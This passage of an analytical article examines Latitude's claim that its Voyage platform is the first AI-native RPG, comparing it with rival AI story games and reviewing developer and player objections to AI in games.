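| The current Voyage | April 2026, in expanded beta | |

Latitude's own marketing weakens its claim that Voyage, launched in 2026, is the first AI-native RPG platform. Its store description for AI Dungeon, an app last updated in May 2025, already called that game the "world's most popular AI-native RPG". The two claims conflict unless a platform is distinct from a game. Even that distinction mostly fails to make Voyage the first, because Friends & Fables let users build worlds and play in them before Voyage launched.

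Hidden Door is less similar to Voyage, but its weaknesses show what Voyage adds. Its makers want to work with authors to turn existing books into playable settings, although most of the early worlds came from works in the public domain. Players usually pick from a few suggested actions. If they type their own action instead, they get new suggestions based on it, which Bicking took to be a form of moderation.

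He played an etiquette tutor in the land of Oz and soon noticed that he almost never failed. He taught wildflowers good manners while still in Kansas, and he killed a giant slug with a salt shaker he had just made up. Eventually he tried to fail on purpose, and did so by trying to seduce a monster with etiquette. Both he and the Scarecrow were injured, but the injury soon disappeared. The game also gave him the objective "Deal with Boq" and marked it complete at the same moment.

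Bicking's main criticism was that nothing was true until the game wrote it down. He gave the example of a chest that the player can open or inspect for traps. The game hasn't settled whether the chest has a trap, so the player's choice changes what was there all along. He compared this to a child who is thinking of a number and always says you guessed it.

Voyage addresses part of this criticism. Its code decides whether an attempt succeeds before the narrator writes, and an authored quest has a fixed condition for completion. Hidden information can also settle a secret in advance, such as the reason for Hollin Bay's bell. But the contents of a chest that no author or model has described yet are as undecided in Voyage as they were in Oz. Unlike Oz, Voyage can record what the player finds, so the contents should stay the same afterwards.

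Voyage as a whole is therefore not the first of its kind. Latitude could more plausibly claim that few earlier AI games combined so many rules in code with worlds that players build and share. Rivals are also following quickly. Craft opened its beta in the same month as Voyage. In October 2026, MacLeod reported in *Fortnite Will Give Kids What They've Always Wanted* that Whenere, the novelist Neal Stephenson's company, was bringing AI storytelling based on *Pride and Prejudice* to Fortnite, which has a far larger audience than any text game.

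### Objections to AI in games

GamesBeat noted in its launch article that AI remains "hugely controversial" among game developers. Players can be hostile too. Holmes (2026), in *Tetris-inspired roguelite Stackflow hit EA last year*, describes a falling-block game that launched on Steam without disclosing that its developer had used AI. Negative reviews followed when the notice appeared. This is only one game, and some of the anger may have been about the late disclosure. Holmes had been thinking that day about a surge of AI-made games in Steam's demo festival, and had just published a column saying he would always prioritize games made by people.

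Other critics care about where a story comes from, however good it is. Kicevski (2026), in *Dwarf Fortress Creator Says AI Will Test What Makes Human Stories Feel Human*, points out that Dwarf Fortress has long produced endless stories without a machine writing finished prose. In Voyage, a machine writes much of the narration.

Walton thinks developers object to AI because they fear for their jobs, as they did when games moved from 2D to 3D art, and he advises them to learn the tools because "there's no stopping it". He has more sympathy with players, and thinks they are right to resent studios that use AI to make the same game faster and worse, especially studios that built their reputation on human craft. He expects players to accept AI once it gives them something they couldn't have had otherwise.

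That reply fits Voyage better than it fits Stackflow. Nobody could hire enough writers to answer whatever a player might type to Ruth Pell, so AI makes a new kind of game possible. But the April figures can't test his prediction, because people who dislike AI games don't sign up to try one. The reply also doesn't help the developers. Walton says Latitude doesn't want to replace human creators or game masters, yet he describes a company where the engine produces the content, AI writes more of the code, and the low-level work needs fewer people over time.

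He also said that when people show a friend a chatbot answer they love, the friend usually shrugs, which supports his critics a little. He believes a story means more to the person who steered it. This would explain how his robot guard could bring him close to tears, and it suggests that players may value an AI story mainly when they steered it themselves.
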